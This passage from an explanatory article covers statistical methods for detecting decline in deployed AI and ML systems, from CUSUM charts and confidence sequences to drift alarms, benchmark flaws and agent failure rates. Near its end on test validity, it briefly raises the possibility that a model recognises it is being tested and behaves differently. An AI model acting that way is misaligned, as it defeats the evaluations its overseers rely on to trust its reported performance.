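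Runs on the same day also share server load and software version, so their errors may be correlated. If there are m runs a day and the correlation between any two of them is ρ, the variance of the monthly average grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 50 runs a day and a correlation of only 0.02, the factor is 1.98, so a month of 1,500 runs gives about the same precision as 760 independent ones. Keeping the daily results as well as the monthly total is useful because the variation between daily scores can reveal this correlation.

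### Alarms on a stream of results

With a 95% margin, a single test has a 5% chance of a false alarm. Testing a stable system every day for 30 days has a 79% chance of producing at least one. Marginlab flags significant changes in daily, weekly and monthly scores, which further raises the chance of a false alarm.

Pooling the results and testing the growing total helps, but repeated testing still raises the false alarm rate. The running average fluctuates around its true value, and each test is another chance to catch it at an extreme. By a standard calculation, an operator who applies a 5% test at five equally spaced points in the growing data has a 14% chance of at least one false alarm, rising to 25% with twenty points.

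Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) demonstrate the effect with simulated coin tosses in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*. They computed an ordinary lower bound on the average, allowing a 10% error rate. When they checked the bound only once, it was wrong about as often as allowed. When they checked it after each new batch of data, the share of simulations in which it had been wrong at least once soon rose above 10%.

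An operator could divide the permitted false-alarm rate among the looks at the data, giving half to the first, a quarter to the second and so on. This controls the overall rate, but later looks get such small shares that the bound stops tightening as data accumulate. Shrinking the shares more slowly works better, but still wastes information because it ignores that successive looks use mostly the same data.

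#### Adding up small shortfalls

Separate daily tests have the opposite problem with slow declines. Twenty slightly poor days in a row may never produce one day bad enough for an alarm. The cumulative sum chart (CUSUM), which the British statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds the shortfalls together. If xₜ is today's score, b the baseline and k a small allowance for noise, the chart tracks

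Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + b − k − xₜ)

and the operator raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold h. The usual choice for k is half the fall that the operator wants to catch. With a baseline of 58 and an allowance of 2, a score below 56 raises the sum and a score above 56 lowers it, though never below zero. Scores of 50, 60, 52 and 48 take it to 6, 2, 6 and 14.

For 50 coin-toss tasks a day, a standard approximation shows that a CUSUM threshold of 35 gives a false alarm on average about every 180 days and detects a four-point fall after about 16 days. To match that false-alarm rate, a rule based on each day's score alone would need an alarm level about 18 points below the baseline, and it would take about 41 days to detect the same fall. If the tasks are fixed and the daily margin is ±8.3 points, as in the earlier example, the CUSUM threshold can drop to 15 and the average delay to about 8 days.

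The chart is sensitive to mistakes in the baseline. If the system's normal score is 56 but the operator sets the baseline at 58, the sum no longer tends to return to zero, and false alarms occur every 38 days instead of every 180. An operator who sets the baseline from one good week may well make this mistake.

#### Bounds that survive repeated looks

Podkopaev and Ramdas use confidence sequences, which are series of intervals that are valid at all times simultaneously. An ordinary 95% interval has a 5% chance of missing the true value at a single sample size fixed in advance, whereas a 95% confidence sequence has at most a 5% chance of ever missing it, however often the operator looks and whenever they stop.

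One way to build such a sequence is through bets. Suppose an operator wants to know whether a model's error rate has risen above 10%. An imaginary gambler starts with $1 and stakes 5% of the current total on each answer being wrong. At a 10% error rate, fair odds pay nine to one, so a wrong answer multiplies the money by 1.45 and a right one by 0.95. If the error rate is 10% or lower, the gambler can't expect to profit and has at most a one in twenty chance of ever reaching $20. An alarm at $20 therefore has a false-alarm rate of at most 5%, with no correction needed for repeated checks. If the error rate has risen to 20%, the gambler typically reaches $20 after about 90 labelled answers. To get a full confidence sequence, the operator runs such bets against every possible error rate and keeps the rates for which the gambler has not yet reached $20.

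The procedure that Podkopaev and Ramdas propose also allows for uncertainty about the baseline and for declines too small to matter:

1. Compute an upper bound U on the model's original error rate from a labelled test set.
2. Choose a tolerance ε, the increase in errors that would justify action.
3. After each new label or batch of labels, compute the lower end L of a confidence sequence for the current error rate.
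4. Raise an alarm when L > U + ε.

The false-alarm rate is at most the sum of the error probabilities of the two bounds. The method makes no assumption about which kind of shift has occurred, but it needs labels for the new cases, though it still works if they arrive late.

The guarantee makes the test less sensitive. In one of the simulations, 1,000 labelled cases gave an upper bound about 2.5 points above the measured error rate. With a measured rate of 10% and a tolerance of five points, the operator would raise an alarm only once the lower bound on the current error rate passed 17.5%. A rise to 16% would almost certainly go unreported. If the rate rose to 20%, an ordinary one-off confidence interval would need about 1,000 new labels for its lower bound to pass 17.5%, and a confidence sequence would need more.

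In return, the operator gets an alarm tied to harm, which can separate damaging changes from milder ones in a way a drift alarm cannot. Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a small network on handwritten digits and then distorted the images. Moving a digit within the image looks like the mildest distortion to a person, but it was the only one that consistently did serious damage, and it set off the alarm. With photographs, they tracked how often a model's list of candidate answers contained the right one, and only the heaviest of three levels of artificial fog was consistently harmful.

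A long healthy period makes a later decline harder to detect. After 1,000 answers at a 10% error rate, the gambler typically has about a hundredth of a cent left, and would then need about 360 answers at the higher error rate, instead of 90, to reach $20. The remedy Podkopaev and Ramdas describe is to start a new test at every point in time and raise an alarm as soon as any test does. With so many tests, a false alarm will come eventually, but the operator can control the average wait. If each test has a false-alarm probability δ, the average wait is at least 1/δ observations. An operator who wants an average of at least 1,000 answers between false alarms can set δ to 0.1%.

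### Correcting a cheap grader with a few human checks

Unlike programming tasks, most chatbot answers don't come with automated tests. A company may use a second model to grade them, at a small fraction of the cost of human review. But the grader also makes mistakes, and a bigger sample makes the average grade more precise without correcting them.

In *Prediction-Powered Inference*, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) combine many scores from an automated grader with a few trusted human scores. The method measures the grader's average error on cases that people have also checked, then subtracts this error from the grader's average on the full set. Survey statisticians call this the difference estimator, and the idea is older than machine learning.

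Suppose an automatic grader passes 92% of 10,000 answers. People check another 400 answers drawn at random from the same traffic. The grader passes 91% of those and people pass 85%, so the grader is too generous by six points. The corrected estimate is

92% − (91% − 85%) = 86%

The uncertainty has two parts, one from the checked answers and one from the rest:

margin = 1.96 × √(σ²_diff / n + σ²_grader / N)

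Here n is 400, N is 10,000, σ²_grader is the variance of the grader's verdicts, and σ²_diff is the variance of the difference between the grader's verdict and the human one. Suppose the two disagree on 32 of the 400 answers, or 8%. The grader must then have passed 28 answers that people failed, and failed 4 that people passed. The variance of the difference is 0.08 − 0.06² = 0.0764, and the margin is ±2.8 points. The 400 human verdicts alone would give 85% with a margin of ±3.5 points, and reaching ±2.8 would take about 640 human verdicts.

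This saving is useful but modest. The 10,000 automatic grades contribute almost nothing to the remaining uncertainty, so another 90,000 would hardly help. Only more human checks or a grader that agrees with people more often would narrow the margin of error much.

A bad grader can make matters worse. If it disagreed with people on 20% of the checked answers, at the same overall pass rates, the margin would be ±4.4 points, wider than without the grader. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this with a weight λ between zero and one:

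estimate = human pass rate + λ × (grader's rate on all answers − grader's rate on checked answers)

A weight λ of one gives the original method, and a weight of zero ignores the grader. The procedure chooses λ from the data. In the example with 8% disagreement, the best value is about 0.8. With 20% disagreement, it is close to zero, which brings the margin back to about ±3.5.

The method works however biased the grader is, but the checked answers have to come from the same population as the others, so an operator can't use answers that users complained about or last year's checks. Graders can drift, for instance when the company that supplies the grading model updates it. Suppose the grader becomes more lenient and passes 95% of answers. With the old six-point correction, the estimate would rise from 86% to 89% even though quality hadn't changed. New human checks remove this error. An operator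 can also regrade a fixed set of old answers every month, since any change in their scores must come from the grader.

Detecting a decline takes more checks than measuring a level. With 400 human checks in each of two months, the margin on the difference between the months is about ±3.9 points, so the operator would miss a four-point fall almost half the time. Detecting a fall of that size with 80% probability takes about 800 human checks a month with the grader and 1,250 without it. This is a small expense for a company with millions of users, but a hospital that needs two specialists to review each scan may not be able to do that many.

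The same checks show whether a proxy can be trusted, which operators seldom establish in any other way. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 academic and industry sources, of which 78 present a monitoring approach or tool. Only nine of those 78 evaluate it in live production, and 45 contain no formal evaluation. The review lists validating proxies as one of six directions for future work. Operators could start cheaply by directly checking a few hundred randomly drawn cases a month and comparing the results with the proxy's values for the same cases.

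### Whether the test measures what users need

The labels, which we have treated as correct so far, can be misleading. Tasks may be faulty or out of date, and a solution that passes may still be useless to the person who asked for it.

A fixed set of tasks misses new kinds of request, so testers can add recent cases. If those are harder than the old ones, the average score will fall even though the system is as good as before. A tester who wants to replace ten of fifty tasks can run the old and new sets side by side for a while and use the difference in scores to link the two series. The tester has to do this while the system is stable, or the adjustment will hide a real decline.

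Many tasks in the best-known coding tests are broken. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI warned in February that SWE-bench Verified was increasingly contaminated, meaning that its problems had leaked into training data, and recommended the newer SWE-bench Pro instead. OpenAI then audited SWE-bench Pro and estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of its tasks are broken. The public set has 731 tasks, according to NeuronFeed's *OpenAI finds 30% of SWE-Bench Pro coding tasks contain evaluation flaws*, so around 220 would be faulty. One of the four kinds of fault is an overly strict test that requires a particular implementation.

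Broken tasks distort a measure of change less than they distort a league table. A task that rejects every correct solution does so both before and after a decline, so the error cancels out. But that task can't be used to detect the decline. If 15 of 50 tasks always fail, a four-point fall on the working tasks appears as 2.8 points overall, and the tester needs about 43% more runs to get the same information. A task whose tests accept wrong solutions is just as useless. Marginlab selects its tasks from SWE-bench Pro, so its share of broken tasks may be higher or lower than 30%.

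Research on code review raises a more serious doubt about automated tests. In 2026, METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, asked four maintainers of three open-source projects to review 296 patches written by AI models. The maintainers, who decide which changes their projects accept, did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. The patches came from SWE-bench Verified. Even after allowing for inconsistency among the reviewers, METR found that they would have rejected roughly half of the patches that had passed the automated tests.

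METR also submitted 47 patches by human programmers that the projects had already accepted, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them this time. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a rate of 34% would count as 50%. After this adjustment, the models scored about 24 points higher on the automated tests than with the maintainers, compared with 35 points before it.

The comparison put the models at one disadvantage, because they got a single attempt, while a human programmer usually revises a patch after feedback. METR does not claim that the models were incapable of acceptable work. The most recent model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the gap may be larger or smaller today.

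The gap varied between models, which makes the tests less reliable for monitoring. If they always scored 24 points too high, they would still show every fall. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude 4 Opus, many more patches passed the automated tests but failed review for poor code quality, while the share that maintainers accepted hardly rose. From Claude 4 Opus to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the gain was mostly in code quality. A bad update could presumably reverse that gain, and a tracker that only runs automated tests would show little or nothing. METR also found weak signs that the gap was growing, by 9.6 points a year. When the analysis included only models that led the field at their release, the figure fell to 4.1 points a year and was not statistically significant.

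Test designers can put the maintainers' standards into the test. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* presents 150 tasks in which a solution passes only if it has no fault that would lead a maintainer to reject it. On the 50 hardest tasks, the best model at publication, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 13.4%. Such a test is good for comparing strong models but too hard for tracking one of them. The fall from 58% to 54% is a loss of about 7% of the successes. At a pass rate of 13%, the same proportional loss is less than one percentage point, and a tester would need more than 10,000 runs to detect it reliably. Monitoring works better with many tasks that the system solves some of the time.

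Human reviewers' standards can also change. METR notes that maintainers' standards may shift as AI models write more of the code they review. A fall in acceptance could then reflect stricter reviewers rather than a worse model. As with an automatic grader, re-submitting a few old patches would show whether standards had changed, though reviewers may remember the patches.

The tester's own equipment can also cause a false decline. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety, reports that staff had to repair faults in the test software during their first large runs, and that hardware and other infrastructure may affect coding scores. Testers can guard against this by running a second model, whose weights and software they control, on the same machines. If both models' scores fall on the same day, the test equipment is the likelier cause.

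Finally, a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, or the company that serves it may recognise the test traffic. Several people in the Hacker News thread worried that the company would easily spot the same 50 tasks coming from the same customer every day. Tests can miss faults even when neither happens, and AI companies have admitted that their own tests missed some that users noticed.

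## Model age and drift alarms compared with measured accuracy

Once the labels have arrived, researchers can check how well model age or a drift alarm would have tracked accuracy. A backtest simulates a past deployment by training a model on data up to some date, running it on later data and comparing its answers with the recorded outcomes. Model age is a good proxy for accuracy if errors rise steadily with it. A drift alarm is a good proxy if it goes off when accuracy falls but not when only the inputs have changed.

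### Thousands of simulated deployments

The often-quoted figure that 91% of machine-learning models get worse with age comes from *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, by Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022). They define a model's age as the time since it was last trained on current data. They used 32 datasets from four industries: two on the weather in Basel, four on waiting times at a hospital's outpatient clinics, 15 on flight delays at US airports and 11 on share prices. On each dataset they tested four common types of model, namely a linear formula (ridge regression), two methods that combine many decision trees (random forest and gradient boosting) and a neural network.

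Each simulated deployment had four steps:

1. Pick a random launch date t₀ and a random age dT.
2. Train the model on the year of data before t₀.
3. Measure its mean squared error (MSE) at launch and again dT days later.
4. Divide the later error by the earlier one: E = MSE(t₀ + dT) / MSE(t₀).

If E is 2, the squared error has doubled and the typical error is about 41% larger. Vela and colleagues ran 20,000 simulations and plotted E against age for every combination of model and dataset. Because the launch dates were random, an unusually hard month affects young and old models alike and doesn't look like ageing.

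The 91% means that 116 or 117 of the 128 combinations of model type and dataset showed a decline. The article gives no threshold for how large a decline had to be, so an operator can't use the figure to judge whether to expect a slight loss or a useless model. The 128 results are also far from independent, because 26 of the 32 datasets cover flights or stocks. Airports have weather and airlines in common, and stocks rise and fall together.

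The curves are more informative than the headline figure because they show how the error changed over time. In some combinations, it grew gradually, no faster than linearly, and sometimes shrank again. In others, the model worked well for a long time and then failed abruptly. In a third group, the median error stayed reasonable but the gap between good and bad deployments widened, which an operator who tracks only the average would miss.

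Flight-delay and waiting-time models showed a yearly cycle in their errors, even though they predicted events less than about an hour ahead. A weather neural network had a stronger cycle, with higher peaks, when trained on three months of data instead of twelve. When errors follow a yearly cycle, a model can be less accurate at six months old than at twelve.

### Why two models age differently on the same data

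On the same weather data, ridge regression stayed accurate for several years, but a neural network broke down after about one. This backtest is convincing evidence that how much a given change in the data hurts accuracy depends on the model. Vela and colleagues go further and conclude that ageing is a separate phenomenon, which drift in the data can trigger but can't fully explain. Taken literally, that conclusion is too strong, because a frozen model's average error can change only if the cases or the right answers change.

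One possible reason is that different types of model behave differently outside the range of their training data. Suppose a share traded between $80 and $120 in the training year and then climbs to $200. A linear formula that bases tomorrow's price on today's can track the rise. A random forest averages outcomes it saw in training, so it will never predict more than $120. A neural network's behavior is hard to predict. Vela and colleagues did not establish which mechanism was responsible in their examples, but they found that a model's settings, the amount of training data and the random starting point can change how it ages.

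A retraining schedule that suits one model may not suit its replacement, even on the same data. A backtest can help set the interval. For each model age, Vela and colleagues computed the share of simulated deployments in which the squared error had stayed below twice its starting value. An operator could retrain before that share falls under, say, 90%. The curves of this share against age differed between model types and datasets, and the share was not always high even for young models.

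### The age of a language model

A language model's age is better measured from its training cutoff, the date its training data end. A model released last month may have been trained on no data from the past year.

The early evidence comes from small models. In *Mind the Gap*, Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021) trained a language model on text up to September 2017 and tested it on articles from 2018 and 2019. They measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely next words that would leave the model just as uncertain. Some months' articles are harder to predict than others, so they compared the old model with a second one trained on the same amount of text, including some from the test period. The old model's perplexity was 6% and 16% higher on two news collections and 8% higher on scientific abstracts. The gap grew with time, fastest for names and numbers.

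Making the model larger did not help, and a smaller model with newer data could beat one that was 60% larger. The model predicted a new word better when the word had already appeared in the text. For words that had recently come into use, perplexity fell from about 695 at the first appearance in an article to 76 at the second, if the first was still in the model's context.

Recent studies find that the training cutoff is a less abrupt limit on a model's knowledge than its name suggests. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) tested models, including GPT-5, on current medical guidelines and grouped the questions by the year of the guideline. Accuracy fell roughly in a straight line as the guidelines got newer, with no sharp drop at the cutoff. A likely explanation is that people keep citing a guideline for years, so a recent one appears in fewer documents.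 A model can therefore be out of date even on matters that its training data cover.

The cutoff is also hard to determine. *LLMLagBench* (2025), which tests models on dated events, found that a single model can have several partial cutoffs because different stages of training add knowledge from different periods. The cutoff dates that companies declare differed from the measured ones by months to years.

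Two models with similar training cutoffs can also differ greatly. *HALLMARK* (2026) tests how well language models spot fabricated citations. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 59.5% of the genuine papers that were newer than its training data. A Pro-tier Google model with a comparable cutoff did much better, which the study attributes to later stages of training. Rewording the prompt alone changed the rate of wrong flags by 10 to 37 percentage points, so a small edit by the operator could hide or mimic substantial ageing.

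The measured decline also depends on how the tester writes the questions. *Test of Time* (2025) tested eight leading models on scientific papers from a 26-month period. Accuracy fell after the training cutoff on fill-in-the-gap questions, but not on questions that a language model had written from the same papers. A model can fill a gap more easily if it saw the sentence in training, so part of the apparent decline comes from memorisation that inflated the accuracy before the cutoff, which never helped users with new problems.

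Search tools reduce the effect of a model's age but don't remove it. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) tested the same two models with and without tools on 115 questions about law that had changed after their training cutoffs. Without tools, Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored between 0.08 and 0.11, out of 1, on legal reasoning and on applying the right version of the law, and ChatGPT 5.1 scored between 0.18 and 0.21. With web search, the models' scores across all measures ranged from 0.25 to 0.67. With a curated collection of statutes, they reached 0.78 to 0.88.

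A newer model still doesn't know what changed after its training cutoff. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) tests models on facts that changed after 16 February 2026. Without search, GPT-5.6 Luna answered 24 of 103 open questions correctly, which gives an idea of how much a model can infer or guess. The study is mainly about models that fail to use evidence in their search results, and one of its measures is how often a model searches but opens no page. For a system with search, the date of the documents and the model's use of them may therefore matter more than the cutoff.

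### How researchers test drift alarms

Most comparisons of drift detectors follow a design from Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*. The experimenter takes labelled images, alters the new ones in a known way and counts how often each detector raises an alarm. The detector that did best used the deployed model's own output scores as a summary of each image. For each of the ten classes, it compares the scores on old and new images with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. F(z) is the share of images with a score of at most z, and the test finds the largest gap between the two curves:

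Z = max over z of |F_old(z) − F_new(z)|

With ten tests, the detector raises an alarm if any of them is significant at the 0.5% level, which keeps the total false-alarm rate at or below 5%.

The detection rate depended heavily on the type of change. With 100 new images, the detector caught strong noise in 63% of trials but the removal of images from one class in only 7%. With 10,000 images, those rates rose to 100% and 70%, but the rate for weak noise was only 10%.

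The alarms also went off for harmless changes. In one test, a model learned to recognise objects from photographs taken on one side and then received photographs from the other side. The detector reported a clear shift, but accuracy did not suffer. In the standard collection of handwritten digits, the training and test images are supposed to be alike, but a slight, harmless difference between their sixes also set off the alarm.

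With enough cases, a drift test will detect differences too small to matter. Solozobov cites work by Eck and colleagues on deployed supply-chain models, where every Kolmogorov–Smirnov test was highly significant but none of the differences was operationally meaningful.

Banks often use the population stability index (PSI) instead, which has a fixed threshold of about 0.2 or 0.25. It sorts cases into groups and adds up

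PSI = Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

In the scan-reading example from the start, the share of blurred scans rose from 10% to 40% and accuracy fell from 92.5% to 85%. The PSI is 0.3 × ln 4 + (−0.3) × ln(2/3), or about 0.54, which sets off the alarm. If the share instead fell from 40% to 10%, accuracy would rise by 7.5 points but the PSI would still be about 0.54, so the PSI alone doesn't show whether accuracy improved or declined.

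### Chest X-rays when COVID-19 arrived

The pandemic caused a large natural shift in data that researchers could study. In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) used 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 at a hospital group in Mississauga, Canada. A model predicted 14 findings from each image. Every month, a detector compared 500 recent images and the model's outputs for them with 500 earlier images and their outputs.

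In the first wave, X-rays with a previously rare pattern became common, and patients with other illnesses stayed away. The detector raised an alarm after some delay and reacted again when the wave ended. The inputs had shifted, but the model's performance hardly changed as measured by AUROC, the probability that the model gives a patient with the finding a higher score than a patient without it.

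Kore and colleagues nevertheless argue that hospitals should monitor the inputs, because a change such as the arrival of COVID-19 may not show up in measured accuracy. Their concern about the labels, which software extracted from radiologists' reports, is reasonable. A new disease might affect how radiologists write their reports and therefore which labels the software extracts, and COVID-19 was not one of the 14 findings. An average over 14 findings can also hide a decline in one of them. When they shifted the data artificially, results for single findings changed more than the averages did.

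They also argue that drift can make the direct test inaccurate. Suppose a model is right for 92% of men and 80% of women, and a hospital checks 90 men and 10 women every month because that used to be its patient mix. The checks show 90.8% accuracy. If the mix reverses, actual accuracy drops to 81.2%, but the checks still show 90.8%. An alarm on the inputs would alert the hospital that it needs a new sample.

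The detector was more sensitive to some changes than to others. Replacing 5% of the images with those of patients aged 18 to 35 was enough to trigger it, but for patients over 65 it took 30%. It detected an added 40% of men with 4,000 images per sample, but with 500 images it failed to detect any added share up to 50%. A small hospital might need months to collect 4,000 X-rays.

Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, showed that detectable drift can be harmless. An X-ray model of the kind they used turns each image into 1,024 internal numbers, h, and computes its outputs as Wh + b. Adding a change δ to h leaves every output the same if Wδ = 0. When they made six such changes, a detector monitoring the internal numbers raised an alarm every time, and one monitoring the outputs never did.

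They then altered the images themselves in 30 ways, for example by adding blur or lowering contrast. The internal detector raised an alarm in 97% of the tests and the output detector in 52%. On unaltered images, each gave only one or two false alarms in 30, so the extra alarms did detect real changes, but they were poor evidence of damage. The internal signals predicted the rise in probability error no better than a constant guess, while the average shift in the model's probabilities predicted it with about half the error of that guess. For AUROC, the internal signal did better. The more useful alarm therefore depends on which kind of decline concerns the operator. Both models performed poorly even on the unaltered images, but two better models showed a similar gap between internal and output alarms.

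### Fraud and loans

In the fraud experiment described earlier, Solozobov altered five months of transactions. The combined monitor detected random noise in the inputs every time, but it never detected a change confined to the fraud labels. The noise it detected in the first month was harmless. The model's F1 score, which combines the share of frauds it catches with the share of its flags that are right, was 0.179 with noise and 0.178 without. By the fifth month, F1 was 0.123 with noise and 0.142 without. When only the labels changed, F1 fell to 0.008 and the monitor did not detect the change. F1 fell that far partly because Solozobov relabelled most of the frauds as legitimate, which left few to find. The reference model was also weak, with an F1 of 0.133 at the start.

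This experiment doesn't give a false-alarm rate. Solozobov counted a detection when the monitor's score fell more than 0.05 below its score for the same month without the disturbance, and operators have no undisturbed copy of the month to compare against. In the companion paper on loans, the raw index would have raised no false alarms, because the PSI of the inputs stayed below 0.07 in the undisturbed months, under its threshold of 0.25. Noise pushed it above 12.

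On the Lending Club loans, input change was over its threshold from 2009, and all four monitors that Solozobov used were over theirs from 2012 onwards, without any artificial disturbance. Calling these false alarms would require knowing the model's accuracy in each year. Adding strong artificial noise to the natural drift changed the combined alarm only in 2011, because after that it was already at its maximum. Whether or not the alarms were false, an operator who had become used to them would have had no warning of a new fault unless they watched the raw numbers.

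The table sets the proxies against what happened to performance.

| Proxy | Change | Effect on performance | Reaction of the proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model age (Vela and colleagues) | Several years of weather | Network failed after a year, linear model did not | Same age for both |
| Time since cutoff (*Asking For An Old Friend*) | New statutes | Large loss without tools, much smaller with a law collection | Same age in both cases |
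| Output scores (Rabanser and colleagues) | Objects seen from the other side | None | Alarm |
| Images and outputs (Kore and colleagues) | First COVID-19 wave | AUROC stable | Alarm, with a delay |
| Internal numbers (Badea and colleagues) | Change that cannot affect outputs | None | Alarm in 6 of 6 tests |
| Combined monitor (Solozobov) | Noise in transactions | None at first, small loss later | Moved in 5 of 5 months |
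| Combined monitor (Solozobov) | Noise and changed labels | Large loss | Moved in 5 of 5 months |
| Combined monitor (Solozobov) | Changed labels only | Near-total loss of F1 | Moved in 0 of 5 months |

The last row is the case in which label-free methods have nothing to go on without an assumption about the change.

### Retraining on a schedule or after an alarm

Operators mostly want to know about a decline so that they can retrain the model. They can retrain at fixed intervals or wait for a trigger. None of these studies compared the two policies directly, so the case for either rests on argument.

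Retraining on a schedule is simple, needs no detector, and makes sense if a backtest shows that errors grow steadily with age. It is a poor defence against sudden events, which are as likely the day after retraining as a year later. If a lender retrains every 90 days, an event at a random time will come 45 days before the next retraining on average. A model that then trains on the past year would have only about 12% of its data from after the event. If outcomes take 12 months to arrive, it would have none. Such a model is already a year old on its first day by the definition that Vela and colleagues use.

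A shorter training period gives recent cases more weight, but it may leave out a season, as in the weather example. Retraining can also change how a model uses its inputs. When Vela and colleagues refitted a waiting-time model on successive three-month periods, a factor such as the patients' average age raised the predicted wait in some versions, lowered it in others and had no effect in the rest. A hospital would have to check each new version, and Vela and colleagues note that high-risk industries have preferred to avoid automatic retraining for similar reasons.

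Retraining only when an alarm goes off avoids retraining a model that still works, provided the alarm responds to a drop in performance. The drift alarms above would have led the Canadian hospitals to retrain after a shift that did not lower AUROC, while the fraud team would have done nothing as F1 collapsed. An alarm based on measured error would be better in both cases, but it needs recent labels. Vela and colleagues list constant access to such labels as one of the conditions for any practical retraining system.

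A compromise that takes less work is to let a drift alarm prompt a direct test of accuracy, and to retrain only if the test confirms a loss. Kore and colleagues recommend alarms for this purpose. Rabanser and colleagues suggest labelling the cases that look least like the old data, which in their experiments meant labelling between one in a thousand and one in a hundred cases. Accuracy on these cases will usually be lower than on the rest, so testing them can reveal that something is wrong but tends to exaggerate the overall loss. The operator would still need a few random checks in months without alarms, because the right answers can change without any change in the inputs.

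### What a backtest leaves out

Backtests can miss concept drift that deployment itself causes, because the model's predictions had no effect on the historical data. No borrower was turned down because of its scores, and nobody learned how to raise them. The Kenyan bank's customers, for example, would not have changed how they used their accounts in response to a model that was run only on past data.

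These studies also test only one version of the model with one set of software, so they miss the effects of new prompts, compressed models and faulty updates. This is a large omission for language models, because companies often change the system around the weights, sometimes without notice.

Finally, researchers clean their data. Vela and colleagues left out datasets with missing records or abrupt changes, and Kore and colleagues dropped images with incomplete records or from rarely used machines. These exclusions are reasonable for a study of natural drift, but they remove the faults that drift alarms are probably best at catching, such as a data feed that goes blank or a supplier that switches from kilometres to miles. If a model suddenly receives zeros for everyone's income, almost any input monitor will raise an alarm within the day. Drift alarms therefore probably perform worse in backtests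 than in ordinary engineering teams, where many faults are of this kind.

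## Session length and running time as predictors of decline

Model age covers months or years, while session length and running time cover minutes to days. Regulators limit the hours that pilots and drivers work because tired people make more mistakes. This reasoning does not apply to language models, which have no part that hours of use could tire.

A language model writes one token at a time. For each token, the software combines the fixed weights with the current context, picks the next token from the resulting probabilities and adds it to the context. Servers cache intermediate results to avoid processing the whole transcript again, but a correct cache contains only what the software could recompute from the transcript. One company confirmed a caching fault that erased a model's earlier reasoning. A session that sits idle overnight resumes where it stopped. If an operator copies the transcript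 of a ten-hour session to another machine with the same software and settings, the next output will have the same probabilities, apart from rounding.

As a session runs, the transcript grows and collects the model's mistakes. When it no longer fits into the context, the software cuts off the oldest part or replaces it with a summary, which may leave out something important. Many agents (programs that let a model take a series of actions on its own) also write notes to files and read them in later sessions, so an error in a note can carry over into a new session.

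The hardware is the only part of a deployed model that physically ages. A defective processor can return a wrong result without an error message, which engineers call silent data corruption. *Cores that don't count* (2021) reports that Google found a few such processor cores per several thousand machines, and that the fault can appear long after installation. Meta's report on its Llama 3 models (2024) covers 54 days of training on 16,384 graphics chips and attributes 6 of 419 unexpected interruptions to silent data corruption. That is about one case per 400 years of chip time, counting only the cases that staff noticed. A faulty chip affects short and long sessions alike, so session length doesn't help find one. Operators can find it by running a calculation with a known result on every machine.

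### More chances to fail, or a higher risk of failing

Exposure and impairment both make long tasks fail more often. Exposure means that long sessions contain more failures because the system has more opportunities to fail, even if it never gets worse. Only impairment is degradation, because it means that the next step is riskier than the same step would have been at the start.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, showed how far exposure alone can go. He used METR's results for AI agents on 170 tasks, mainly in software and research engineering, and assumed that an agent runs the same risk of failure in every minute of a task. The chance of success is then

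success(t) = 2^(−t/T)

where t is the time a human would need for the task and T is the agent's half-life. With a half-life of 2 hours, the agent succeeds at 50% of two-hour tasks, 25% of four-hour tasks and 80% of tasks that take 39 minutes. The risk is nevertheless about 0.58% in every minute, from the first to the last. An agent that has got through the first two hours has the same 50% chance of getting through the next two as it had at the start.

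In this model, checking the agent's work improves its chance of success, because after a failure it has to redo only the latest part. Restarting it after two hours has no effect. If an operator splits a four-hour task into four one-hour parts, checks each one and allows one retry per part, the chance of success rises from 25% to about 70%, assuming perfect checks and independent retries.

In the formula, t is the time a human would need to do the work, not how long the agent has been running. A fast agent may complete a day's human work in twenty minutes, so an operator can't determine t from running time alone.

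Ord found that this one-parameter curve fitted the data about as well as METR's two-parameter curve, though he did not run a formal comparison. The one-parameter curve predicts that the task length for 80% success is 0.32 times the length for 50%. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had estimated 15 minutes for 80% and 59 minutes for 50%, a ratio of 0.25.

Hamilton (2026) then let the risk change over the course of a task by fitting a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying lifespans:

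success(t) = exp(−(t/λ)^κ)

The parameter λ sets the time scale. If κ is 1, the risk is constant, as Ord had assumed. If κ is above 1, the risk rises as the task goes on, as with a car part that wears out, and if κ is below 1, it falls. Hamilton found a κ below 1 for every model. It was between 0.6 and 0.9 for the strongest models and about 0.37 for humans. Ord accepted the result and withdrew his assumption of constant risk in a February 2026 post, *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*.

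A mixture of easy and hard tasks can make an agent's risk of failure appear to fall as a task goes on, the opposite of fatigue, even if the risk is constant within every task, as Ord noted in a footnote in 2025. Suppose the agent's half-life is 30 minutes on half of the tasks and 8 hours on the rest. It will succeed at 45% of two-hour tasks and 36% of four-hour tasks, while a single half-life fitted to the first figure would predict 20% for the second. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that every Weibull curve with a κ of 1 or less is compatible with both a constant and a rising risk within tasks, so more data of the same kind would not show how the risk changes within a task.

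Zhao's remedy is to run each task several times. If the risk of failure is constant within a task, completing a two-hour task twice is as likely as completing a four-hour task of the same kind once (36% in the example above). If the risk rises within a task, failure is more likely in the second half of the four-hour task than in the first, so two successes at two hours are more likely than one success at four.

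When Zhao applied this to METR's published runs, all five leading models in the older of two data releases, including o3 and GPT-5, showed signs of a rising risk. In the newer release, three of five models did when Zhao compared runs from separate batches, but none of ten did when he compared all runs and kept only tasks whose length came from timed human attempts. Zhao found no clear evidence of a falling risk for any model in either release.

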